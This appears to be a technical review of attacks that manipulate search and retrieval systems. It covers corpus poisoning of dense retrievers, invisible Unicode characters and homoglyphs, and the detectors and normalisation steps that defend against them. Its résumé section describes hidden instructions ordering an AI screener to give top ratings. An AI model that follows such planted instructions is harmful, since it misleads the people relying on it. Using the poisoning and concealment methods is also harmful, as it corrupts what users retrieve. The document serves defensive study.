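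*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to fill search results with nonsense. The program changes as many of a document's words as possible while keeping its vector nearly the same. A small neural network shifts the vectors of individual tokens, and a second network, trained to recover text from such vectors, turns them back into words. The attacker needs full access to the retriever but sees no queries. The attack promotes a new nonsense document that the attacker adds to the collection, not an existing page.

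In the main test, the researchers took up to 100 queries from each of six datasets, found the document that the retriever SimLM ranked first for each query, and made a nonsense version of it. The nonsense version reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the dataset, and the top 50 for 51% to 79%. An older gradient-based method got documents into the top ten more often, for 45% to 77% of queries, but took longer on every dataset, about four times as long on average.

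One of their control methods replaced 30% of a document's tokens with random ones, without using the query or the retriever. The damaged copies reached the top ten for only 10% to 22% of the queries for which the originals had ranked first, so random damage can push a document down the rankings without knowledge of the query. Homoglyphs may have a similar effect because they turn words into unrelated fragments, but they would leave the page looking the same.

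### Hiding a document from unknown queries

To hide a document, an attacker could minimise the average similarity instead of maximising it. But a low average can conceal one query that still finds the page. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, therefore minimise the highest similarity to any query on the topic:

minimise the maximum over q of s(q, d′)

The attacker can read a document and add ten tokens to the end, as a Wikipedia editor could, but doesn't know the queries, the retriever or the other documents. A language model writes sample queries. The program then alternates between changing the added tokens to move the document away from the closest query and changing the queries to bring them nearer to the document again. Changing the queries keeps the attack from working only against the particular wordings in the sample. The program runs on a substitute model, Qwen1.5-4B,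 and takes about 23 seconds per document.

The researchers attacked all the correct answers in four collections of 50,000 to 62,000 documents and tested seven retrievers. They measured recall, the share of correct documents that the retriever finds, in the top 50. Recall fell most on Qwen1.5-7B, from 0.442 to 0.375, a relative drop of 15%. It fell by 3% to 11% on five others and by about 1% on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. An attacker can therefore hide some documents without knowing the query, but adding ten tokens leaves most documents findable. The largest drop was on a model from the same family as the substitute, which probably made the attack easier.

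The study roughly compares the two objectives. On Qwen1.5-7B, minimising the summed similarity to fixed sample queries left average recall in the top 50 unchanged at 0.442. Minimising the maximum, with queries that adapt, lowered it to 0.434. Most of the effect came from a third change, comparing the texts by the substitute's initial token vectors instead of its final embeddings, which lowered recall to 0.375. Li, Cao and colleagues credit the adaptive queries with most of the attack's success, but their figures for this retriever don't support that. On Google's EmbeddingGemma, the adaptive queries did account for more of the drop than the change of vectors, but the whole drop was only two percentage points.

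They also tried the attack in reverse, to promote a randomly chosen document for unrelated queries. Recall in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They don't expect the method to help a document that is already relevant, because it moves documents into or out of a topic rather than changing their order within one.

A common way to catch such additions is to look for high perplexity. The added tokens raised the perplexity of every document in the test, but a filter set to remove the 100 highest-perplexity documents in the original collection would catch only 3% to 11% of the edited ones. No edited document exceeded the highest perplexity in the original collection. The test averaged perplexity over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of ten odd tokens at the end, so a filter that scored each sentence separately might do better.

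### Does the attack carry over to another retriever?

An attacker who doesn't know the query often doesn't know the retriever either, and so has to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Led to Mislead* that such attacks weaken when the substitute and the target differ in design or training data. Their own attack learns from the target's rankings instead of a substitute, but the attacker must know the query.

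Readable text about the right subject seems to transfer well between retrievers, because the added words have much the same meaning in any competent model. Chen and colleagues developed documents using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and found that 75.1% of them reached the top five on BGE-M3, a retriever from a different developer.

Strings of odd tokens have worked in some tests and failed in others. The gibberish documents in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* almost never worked on a second model. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, one gradient-based attack reached the top five in at most 1.4% of trials on single facts, but another did so in 66% to 98%. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found that their nonsense documents transferred better than those of the older gradient-based method. They suggest this is because their documents resemble natural text more closely,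 but they did not test this explanation.

Li, Cao and colleagues measured transfer most directly. When the added tokens reduced a document's similarity to the real query on the substitute, the similarity also fell on the target in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the collection. It fell by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 8% of these cases.

### What carries over to Unicode edits

The same averaged objective applies here, so any of the search methods described earlier, including beam search, can score an edited page against the mean query vector instead of a single query. But Stambolic and colleagues found that promotion with invisible characters worked poorly even when every query was known. An attacker who has to satisfy many queries at once should do no better than one who can tailor the edits to each query, if both search equally thoroughly.

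The success rates of the attacks with visible text probably don't apply to Unicode edits. Ben-Tov and Sharif could choose 100 tokens freely, and Chen and colleagues could write whole sentences that echo the likely questions. Unicode edits can't add a topical word that readers would see, but they can break up existing words, add characters that mean little to the model or, with a well-placed split, expose a word inside a longer one.

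Breaking up words might still help a page that covers two subjects. Disrupting the words about one subject might move the page's vector towards the centre of the other. The attacker would only need to know the query's subject, not its exact wording. But the disrupted words leave fragments, which could pull the vector somewhere else.

Unicode edits also transfer less reliably between retrievers than visible words do, because tokenisers may treat them differently. A zero-width space that moves a document in the right direction on a byte-level model has no effect on a retriever with BERT's tokeniser, which deletes it. An attacker who doesn't know the target would have to test edits on substitutes with different tokenisers and keep only those that help on all of them, which leaves fewer to choose from.

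Hiding a page should suffer less from these problems. The attacker doesn't have to steer the page towards a particular point, and homoglyphs survive both kinds of tokeniser and damage the words. The attacker can also edit far more than the ten tokens that Li, Cao and colleagues allowed, because the visible text stays the same. A page full of homoglyphs may therefore stay hidden for almost any query.

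## Do readers or automatic filters notice the edits?

Readers probably miss most well-chosen Unicode edits, but the evidence is weaker than the many papers calling them "imperceptible" suggest. Much of it comes from researchers looking at the edits on their own screens. Software can find most of these edits in English text with two simple rules, but in a large multilingual collection, most of what it flags could be false positives.

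### What appears on screen

Stambolic and colleagues checked their invisible characters only by eye, and they warn that other software may display them differently. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a more systematic check. The researchers rejected any character that appeared as a visible symbol or disturbed the layout in any of three settings, which left 130 of the 235 characters. They later dropped nine more that control text direction.

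A company that wants to hide bad news in a PDF filing has far fewer characters to choose from than someone who edits a web page. Of the 130 characters that passed the first check, only 20 stayed both invisible and recoverable in a PDF set in DejaVu Sans, and only two in Helvetica. When the researchers copied text out of the PDF, Chrome's viewer kept 19 of the 20, Acrobat Reader kept six and Firefox kept none. All 130 survived in posts on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub.

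How closely a homoglyph resembles the original character depends on the font. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* excludes characters that are merely similar, because the resemblance varies by font and people disagree about it. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* shows a character that is listed as a look-alike for the digit 7 but looks quite different from it, and its researchers chose readable substitutes by eye.

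Boucher and colleagues used their hand-picked homoglyphs only on Elasticsearch. For Google and Bing, they used pages with randomly chosen homoglyphs, which might have looked odd to a reader. They expect attackers to avoid the deletion characters because these leave marks in most browsers.

### Tests with people

In *ShamFinder*, Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge look-alike characters to learn how similar two characters must be to confuse someone. They were building software to find fake domain names. They drew 52,457 characters in the font GNU Unifont as 32 × 32-pixel black-and-white images and counted the pixels that differed between each pair.

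They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how confusing pairs of characters were, from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). The first experiment used 180 pairs of a lower-case Latin letter and a possible look-alike, with 20 pairs for each difference from zero to eight pixels. After exclusions, 10 participants remained. Pairs that differed by four pixels had an average score of 3.57 and a median of 4 ("confusing"). At five pixels, the average fell to 2.57 and the median to 2 ("distinct"). One more pixel of difference, out of about a thousand, therefore made the characters clearly easier to tell apart, at least when people saw them together.

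A second experiment, with 28 participants, tested the Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters. The median score for 30 pairs from the table was again 4, but participants often called some pairs "very distinct". An attacker who takes substitutes from the table without looking at them will sometimes choose a character that looks clearly different from the original.

The study is only indirect evidence about web pages. Suzuki and colleagues excluded any worker who called two identical images distinct, which removed careless workers but also guaranteed a high score for identical pairs. Readers might also still notice a character rated "confusing" when it appears in a word. Most of the look-alikes for o on the researchers' list were accented letters, and many readers would spot an accent in "dog".

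In another respect, the test made look-alikes easier to spot than they would be in ordinary reading. The participants saw both characters side by side and knew they had to compare them, while someone reading a web page has no original to compare it with. The study did not cover invisible characters or reversed text.

A more direct test would give people whole pages to read, some of them edited, without telling them what to look for. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for search manipulation.

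### Two rules for finding edits

Software can inspect the text's code points instead of its appearance on the page. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses two rules to find hidden text in job applications. The first flags every character Unicode classes as formatting, including the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner, and the direction controls. The second flags any word that mixes Latin letters with letters from another alphabet.

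Barach tested the rules as part of a larger detector that also looks for hidden page elements and suspicious wording. Of his 104 artificial résumés, 72 contained an instruction to the AI system that screens applicants, such as an order to give the top rating. The detector caught all eight résumés with zero-width characters and all eight with homoglyphs, and flagged none of the 32 clean ones. He had paraphrased the instruction in half of the attacks to get past the wording check. That check missed all four paraphrased instructions in plain text, so it was probably the character rules that caught the paraphrased ones with Unicode edits.

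These samples are too small to establish error rates. Even if the résumés were a random sample of real ones, a detector that catches eight out of eight could have a true success rate as low as 69%, and one with no false alarms in 32 documents could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 9% (both at 95% confidence). Barach wrote both the attacks and the detector, and he warns against treating zero false alarms as a guarantee.

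The first rule has a gap that his test could not reveal. Unicode has only 235 control and format characters, so at least 147 of the 382 invisible characters that Stambolic and colleagues used must belong to other classes. A detector could catch many of these by checking for a broader Unicode property, "default ignorable", which marks characters that software should normally not display. Backspace needs its own rule because it is a control character rather than a formatting character, but ordinary web text does not need it.

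The second rule misses a word whose letters all come from one foreign alphabet, because the word doesn't mix alphabets. It also misses look-alikes within the Latin alphabet, such as the capital I in "paypaI". To find these, software has to compare the word with the one it imitates. Suzuki and colleagues compared 955,512 domain names containing non-English characters with the 10,000 most popular .com sites. They found 436 imitations with the Consortium's table and 3,280 after adding their own list of look-alikes, so the number a detector finds depends heavily on its list. But they counted every name that matched letter by letter, and some of these may be legitimate names with an accent.

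Since 2017, Firefox and Chrome have warned readers about domain names that mix certain alphabets by showing the name in the address bar as a code beginning "xn--". Suzuki and colleagues object that few people can read the code or tell from it what is wrong. The browsers also allow Latin letters with Chinese characters, because legitimate names combine them. The warning covers only the address, so a homoglyph in the text of the page doesn't trigger it.

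Many systems that process web text don't look for these characters. For the study of invisible characters, researchers rebuilt six published pipelines for cleaning language-model training data. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth removed seven. Some pipelines gave text containing the characters a lower quality score, which could exclude a page without anyone noticing why. Search engines may clean text differently.

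### Comparing the stored text with the displayed page

A system can also draw the page, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the stored text. *Out of Sight* uses a similar comparison to keep its own edits invisible. It displays the original and the edited text in several formats, such as plain text and HTML, reads both with OCR, and calculates

difference = edit distance / length of the longer text

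The edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If the two OCR readings are identical, the distance is 0 and OCR cannot detect the edit.

A search engine doesn't have the unedited text, so it would have to compare the OCR reading with the stored code points. If "bank" contains a zero-width space, the stored word has five characters and the OCR reading has four, a difference of 1/5. Replacing the "a" with a Cyrillic "а" gives a difference of 1/4, provided that the OCR program reads it as Latin. In principle, this method needs no list of suspicious characters, but OCR also makes errors. On a page of 4,500 letters, a program that misreads one letter in a thousand would produce four or five false differences, enough to conceal a single edited letter.

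Displaying every page is also slow. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of instructions hidden in web pages to mislead AI systems, describes loading each page in Chrome and waiting 30 seconds for it to finish. At that rate, one browser would take 347 days to load a million pages. Barach's detector took about a third of a millisecond per document, or less than six minutes for a million, although his résumés averaged only 462 characters.

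The survey's software found the relevant text on the page and checked whether the browser had hidden it, for example by making it tiny or the same colour as the background. It did not use OCR. These checks would not catch a zero-width space in an ordinary visible paragraph, because the paragraph itself passes all of them.

### Scoring improbable text

Before researchers looked for odd code points in this setting, they tried to recognise manipulated documents by their language. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark from MS MARCO passages and three attacks that raise a passage's rank without Unicode edits. One swaps words for near-synonyms, another puts trigger words at the start, and the third inserts a sentence that links the passage to the query.

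The table shows how often each detector classified a passage correctly. Half the passages were clean, so guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa is the language model the researchers trained as a classifier.

| Detector | Swapped words | Trigger words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% |
| Grammar model | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on all three attacks | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |
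| RoBERTa trained on swapped words only | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Perplexity was poor at detecting manipulated passages because their scores were similar to those of normal passages. The trained classifier was very good at detecting the attacks it had seen but failed on the others. A classifier trained on these three attacks might therefore miss Unicode edits, although nobody tested that.

The benchmark also measured the damage from false alarms. The researchers scored rankings by the position of the first relevant passage in the top ten, where 1 is a perfect score. The attacks lowered the score from 0.392 to 0.360. Removing every passage that the perplexity detector flagged lowered it further, to 0.273, because the detector also flagged relevant passages. Filtering instead with RoBERTa trained on all three attacks brought the score back up to 0.384.

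Unicode edits might stand out more than synonyms, since a Cyrillic letter in an English word is far less probable. But the result would depend on the tokeniser. If it deletes zero-width characters, adding them would not change the perplexity score. A single edited name would also barely change the average perplexity of a long page, the same weakness that let ten added tokens pass the perplexity filter in *Someone Hid It!*.

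### Who else uses these characters

A filter that flags every zero-width joiner or non-joiner would flag much of the Persian web. Persian writers use the non-joiner inside many words to stop two letters from connecting, for instance between the verb prefix "mi-" and the rest of the verb. In Hindi and other Indian languages, the two characters control whether neighbouring consonants merge into one shape. Many emoji also contain the joiner. The emoji for a woman working at a computer, for example, is a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop. Arabic and Hebrew pages may contain characters that control text direction, and web designers in any language use the soft hyphen, another formatting character, to mark where a long word may break.

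Words can also mix alphabets without any intent to deceive. Biologists write TNFα, with a Greek letter, for a protein, and the Japanese word for T-shirt, Tシャツ, starts with a Latin T. Other mixtures are typing mistakes, like those Wikipedia's engineers built their homoglyph filter to repair. By their counts, a rule that matched the same words would flag at most 0.3% of the English articles in their sample and 11% of the Russian ones.

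A better rule would depend on the neighbouring characters. A non-joiner between two Persian letters is normal, and so is a joiner between two emoji, but either is suspicious between two Latin letters. This rule would remove many false alarms without giving up much protection for English pages. It would protect Persian pages less, because an attacker could add or remove non-joiners where careful and careless writers already differ in their use of them.

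An operator could also flag only pages with many edits. That would catch pages like those in the altered Wikipedia, which have an edit at every letter, and ignore a stray soft hyphen. But it would miss a disinformation campaigner who changes only one letter in the name of a drug.

### How many alarms would be correct?

When edited documents are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose somebody has edited 1,000 of the million documents in a collection. A detector that catches 99% of them finds 990. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 clean documents, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 10,980 flags are correct.

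| Clean documents flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 990 | 89,910 | 1% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |

The first row uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with Barach's 32 clean résumés. Catching the last 1% of edited pages would hardly change any row, so a filter designer gains much more by reducing false alarms.

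The result depends just as much on how common the edits are, which nobody knows for search. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés in which roughly 1% contained hidden instructions, though some of these were hidden in other ways, such as with white text. If 1% of the million documents were edited, about half the documents flagged by the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be edited ones.

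How an operator handles a flag should depend on these numbers. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them, because a false alarm harms a real applicant. At one minute each, the 10,980 flags in the example would take 183 hours to review. A search engine with billions of pages would need a much lower false-alarm rate, and a much larger test to prove it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 clean documents, drawn from all the languages the engine covers, with no false alarms.

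## Can normalisation undo the edits?

Normalisation rewrites text in a standard form, so that a computer stores strings that look the same in the same way. It can undo most Unicode edits in English text, but only in combination with other steps, because no single step repairs every kind of edit. For a retriever, the cleaned page doesn't have to match the original exactly. It is enough that cleaning gives the same result for the original page d and the edited page d′:

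clean(d′) = clean(d)

If this holds and the retriever uses only the cleaned text, both versions get the same score for every query, so the edit does not affect the ranking.

### The standard forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. The two that matter most here are NFC and NFKC. To put a text into NFC, a program takes three steps:

1. Split every combined character into its parts, so that é becomes a plain e and an accent.
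2. Put several accents on the same letter into a fixed order.
3. Join the parts again wherever Unicode has a single character for them.

NFC converts both ways of storing é to the same code point. Because it merges only canonically equivalent strings, it rarely changes anything a reader could care about, but it also has no effect on the four families of edit. Web standards recommend NFC for all content.

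NFKC's first step also replaces compatibility variants. The joined letters ﬁ become f and i, and the full-width letters found in East Asian text become ordinary ones. No-break spaces become ordinary spaces, including the narrow one that could join words to make a page count as shorter in keyword search.

However, NFKC leaves a Cyrillic а and a zero-width space in place, because neither is a compatibility variant of another character.

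NFKC can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly and compares it to changing capitals to lower case, which helps with matching but is not always appropriate for the text itself.

### Invisible characters, direction controls and deletions

To remove invisible characters, a program can delete every code point with the "default ignorable" property. A list in Android's source code contains 4,173 of them, including the zero-width space, the two joiners and the direction controls. Most are not yet in use. According to Servo's documentation for *DefaultIgnorableCodePoint*, Unicode will assign new characters of this kind within the same ranges. A program that uses the property therefore covers future characters too, unlike one with a hand-made list.

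To undo a reordering edit, a program must put the letters in the order in which they appear on screen before it deletes the direction controls. It can work out that order from Unicode's published rules for text that runs in both directions. If a file contains a right-to-left override followed by "drac", the reader sees "card", but deleting the override alone leaves "drac". Boucher and colleagues left reordering out of their test of summarising software because they could not guarantee that they would clean the summaries properly.

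Deletion characters need a separate rule. Backspace and delete are ASCII characters, which no standard normalisation form changes, and they are not default ignorable. If a program removes only the backspace from "carx", backspace, "d", it gets "carxd", so it has to remove the x as well. Most browsers leave a trace of the edit, so the cleaned text may still differ from what readers see. An operator could therefore reasonably flag the page instead of trying to repair it.

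### The skeleton of a word

The standard method for look-alikes comes from Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It converts each string into a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. A program builds the skeleton as follows:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on screen, and swap mirrored symbols such as brackets where necessary.
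2. Split combined characters into their parts.
3. Remove default-ignorable characters.
4. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group, using the Consortium's table.
5. Split combined characters again.

Replacing the Cyrillic а with a Latin a gives both spellings of "paypal" the same skeleton, the form used to compare them. This method also catches "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, which a rule against mixed alphabets would miss.

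The standard offers a shortcut that skips the reordering when a string contains no letters from a right-to-left alphabet. Using it on web text would be a mistake, because an override also reverses Latin letters. The shortcut is safer for user names and domain names, which the standard is mainly meant for, because they normally can't contain direction controls.

The table shows which edits each step repairs on its own.

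| Edit | NFC | NFKC | Removing default-ignorable characters | Full skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letter | No | Yes | No | For some letters |
| Cyrillic а for Latin a | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zero-width space | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Override and reversed letters | No | No | No, the letters stay reversed | Yes |
| X and backspace | No | No | No | No |

### One word through the pipeline

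Suppose a page contains the word "card" with four edits: a full-width c, a Cyrillic а, a zero-width space after the а, and an x followed by a backspace, inserted after the r. The file then stores seven code points instead of four.

| Step | Stored characters | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Edited word | full-width c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, r, x, backspace, d | 7 |
| NFC | No change | 7 |
| NFKC | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, r, x, backspace, d | 7 |
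| Carry out the deletion | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, r, d | 5 |
| Remove default-ignorable characters | c, Cyrillic а, r, d | 4 |
| Replace look-alikes | c, a, r, d | 4 |

The order of the steps can affect the result. If an attacker puts a zero-width space between the x and the backspace, some software may delete only the invisible character and leave the x on screen. A program that removed invisible characters before applying backspaces would delete the x, although readers can see it.

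NFKC also disagrees with the look-alike table on 31 of the roughly 6,565 characters the table maps, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One is the long s of old books (ſ), which NFKC turns into s, the letter it represents, while the table turns it into f, the letter it resembles. NFKC should therefore come first if the aim is to recover words.

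### Why the index and the query need the same treatment

An operator who normalises only the pages or only the queries creates new mismatches between them. The table shows the results for keyword search when the query is a single word and a Cyrillic а replaces a Latin a.

| What the operator cleans | Clean query, edited page | Edited query, edited page | Edited query, clean page |
|---|---|---|---|
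| Nothing | No match | Match | No match |
| Pages only | Match | No match | No match |
| Queries only | No match | No match | Match |
| Both | Match | Match | Match |

Cleaning only the pages stops an attacker from hiding them, but anyone who pastes an edited word into the search box gets no results. Cleaning only the queries stops edited queries from surfacing the attacker's page, but it hides the edited pages from everyone. When the operator cleans both, an edited query still finds the attacker's page, but it also finds the ordinary pages that contain the word, so the attacker no longer benefits from a unique string.

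The same applies to a dense retriever, which stores its document vectors in advance. If the operator adds a cleaning step, the system has to recompute the vector of every document the step changes, or the edited pages will keep their old vectors.

### Why a skeleton is better for matching than for display

Skeletons often look wrong to a reader. The table replaces m with r and n, because the pair looks like an m in many fonts, so "modem" becomes "rnodern". A search engine should therefore show readers the original text and use the skeleton only internally. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, which programs compare but people never read, and says skeletons "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

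Even for matching, skeletons cause false matches. "Modern" becomes "rnodern", so a search for either would find the other. The Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop". These collisions are acceptable when a website checks whether a new user name resembles an existing one, because at worst somebody has to pick another name. In a search engine, they would add irrelevant results to ordinary searches.

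Capital letters cause a further problem, because most search systems ignore case and skeletons don't. The table maps a capital I to a lower-case l, so "India" and "india" have different skeletons, and a search for one would miss the other. Converting everything to lower case first solves this but breaks other mappings. The Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B, but its lower-case form в doesn't look like b. A better table for search would map each look-alike capital to the Latin capital, and the text could then be converted to lower case.

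Skeletons are even less suitable for a dense retriever. Its neural network has learned the meaning of "modem", but "rnodern" was probably very rare in its training data, so the cleaned text must still consist of normal words.

Stored skeletons also need maintenance, because the Unicode Consortium can change the look-alike table in any new version. Operators then have to rebuild every index that uses it. The two latest versions came out in September 2025 and August 2026, so operators could have to do this about once a year. NFC and NFKC don't have this problem, because the Consortium guarantees that their results won't change for characters already in Unicode.

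A search engine could limit the damage by keeping its normal index and storing the skeletons in a second one with less weight. An edited page could then still appear for a clean query, but below pages that match the query exactly. Wikipedia's filter for mixed-alphabet words works similarly.

### What other languages lose

Some languages need the characters that a cleaning step removes. In the Unicode Consortium's Persian example, the same six letters mean "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. If a search engine removes the character, the two spellings become identical. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala looks unacceptable without its zero-width joiner.

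The loss is smaller in an index than on screen. If the engine normalises pages and queries the same way, a search for the Persian "a letter" still finds the right pages, along with some about "names of". Removing the non-joiner may also help people who leave it out when they type. Normalisation does more harm when a program overwrites the page itself or passes the cleaned text to a language model that quotes it.

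The standard also describes a compromise in which software checks the neighbouring characters and keeps a joiner or non-joiner only where it normally changes how the text looks. The Consortium wrote these rules for names rather than running text. It expects them to have little effect on speed because the characters are rare. The rules still allow some joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil, for example, needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules permit look the same with or without it.

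### How much of the text comes back?

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how well cleaning recovers the original text, as part of a study of software that detects AI-written text. They took 2,160 English documents from the RAID collection, two-thirds of them written by people, and used versions with zero-width characters or homoglyphs. They deleted the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 mappings, and applied NFKC. They then compared the results with the originals by trigram similarity, which measures how many three-character sequences two texts share, with a score of 1 meaning all of them.

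| Edit | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Documents restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |

The 3% of zero-width documents that were not restored exactly differed from the originals only because NFKC had changed characters that were already in the original text. This wouldn't affect a retriever that cleans every document, since the originals would change in the same way.

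The homoglyph result is a real failure with a simple cause. The attack replaced capital I with a Greek or Cyrillic look-alike, but the table of 47 contained only the Greek one. If the attack chose between them at random, a document with three capital I's had a one-in-eight chance of being restored exactly. Normalisation restored everything else in these documents correctly, which is why the similarity was so high.

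A larger table would have closed this gap, so Shill and Nandi also tested the Unicode standard's 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters. They compared the two tables on RAID and a second collection, DetectRL, whose homoglyph attack uses different characters.

| Measure | 47 mappings | 1,861 mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
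| Clean documents altered, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Clean documents altered, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The small table did well on RAID because the researchers had designed it for that attack. On DetectRL it missed more than a third of the substitutions, and an attacker who knew the table could avoid it completely. The large table reversed nearly all the substitutions in both collections but changed many more clean documents. It also made four of the nine AI-text detectors wrongly flag more human writing, while the small table did so for none. One reason is that the large table turns a look-alike capital I into a lower-case l, which leaves a misspelled word.

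Cleaning the text with the small table returned all nine detectors to their original detection rate for AI-written text edited with zero-width characters. For text edited with homoglyphs, the detectors reached between 86% and 104% of their original rate.

These detection rates are only indirect evidence about search. A detector classifies a whole document, so a few damaged words make little difference, but a retriever may depend on a single word. If the only letter that cleaning misses is the I in "IBM", the page may have a similarity of 0.99 to the original and still score 0 in a keyword search for "IBM". The figures for exact recovery are better evidence, because a page that is restored exactly will rank as it did before, whatever the retriever. But Shill and Nandi used only English text and did not test direction controls or deletion characters.

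The Google results from 2023 come closer to testing cleaning in a working search engine, since Google apparently ignored the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. But they show only whether a page reached the first ten results. A full test would rank the same pages for the same queries before the edits, after the edits and after cleaning. It would also measure how much cleaning changes the results for unedited pages.

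### Reading the page as an image

An operator could index an OCR reading of each page instead of comparing that reading with the stored text. In principle this handles all four families of edit, since the index then contains what a reader would see.

OCR makes mistakes that a character table doesn't. If it misreads one letter in a thousand, it gets about one five-letter word in 200 wrong. This hardly matters for a word that occurs several times on a page, but if a five-letter name occurs only once per page, the index would miss it on about one page in 200. OCR also confuses the same shapes as people do. In many fonts, a capital I and a lower-case l look identical, and the program has to guess from the context whether a letter is Latin or Cyrillic.

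The time needed to display every page is probably the greater obstacle. Using OCR only on pages that a character filter has flagged would be more practical. The filter in the earlier example flags 10,980 documents in a million. At 30 seconds each, a single browser could load those in just under four days, while the whole collection would take almost a year.

### Proposed defences and current defaults

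Boucher and colleagues suggest two defences for search engines but tested neither. The simpler one is to warn the user when a query contains suspicious characters, for example by highlighting them in the search box. An operator can add this to an existing engine without rebuilding the index. It would help the reader who pastes the edited name of a drug, but it does nothing about hidden pages, and in a RAG system nobody may see the warning.

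Their more thorough proposal is a cleaning step that removes invisible characters, applies the effects of control characters and replaces homoglyphs with common letters. They admit that homoglyphs are the hardest part and point to Punycode, the "xn--" code for domain names, as a precedent. The precedent is loose because Punycode gives every string its own code, so the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of "paypal" stay different, whereas a search engine has to merge them.

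Elasticsearch's default analyser doesn't normalise text. This fits its poor results in the 2023 tests, although Boucher and colleagues don't state which settings they used. The optional ICU plugin includes a normaliser that, by default, applies NFKC and case folding (a more thorough form of lower-casing) and removes default-ignorable characters.

The operator can run this normaliser before or after the tokeniser. The normaliser repairs a word containing a zero-width space only if it runs first, because the tokeniser splits the word at that space. In either order, the normaliser leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged, so the operator also needs a separate table of look-alikes.

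Embedding models' tokenisers differ in how they clean text. BERT's deletes formatting characters. SentencePiece, a tokeniser library used with many multilingual models, applies a variant of NFKC by default, while the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen models applies only NFC. None of them replaces a Cyrillic а with a Latin one, so anyone who builds a dense retriever on these models has to add that step before tokenisation.
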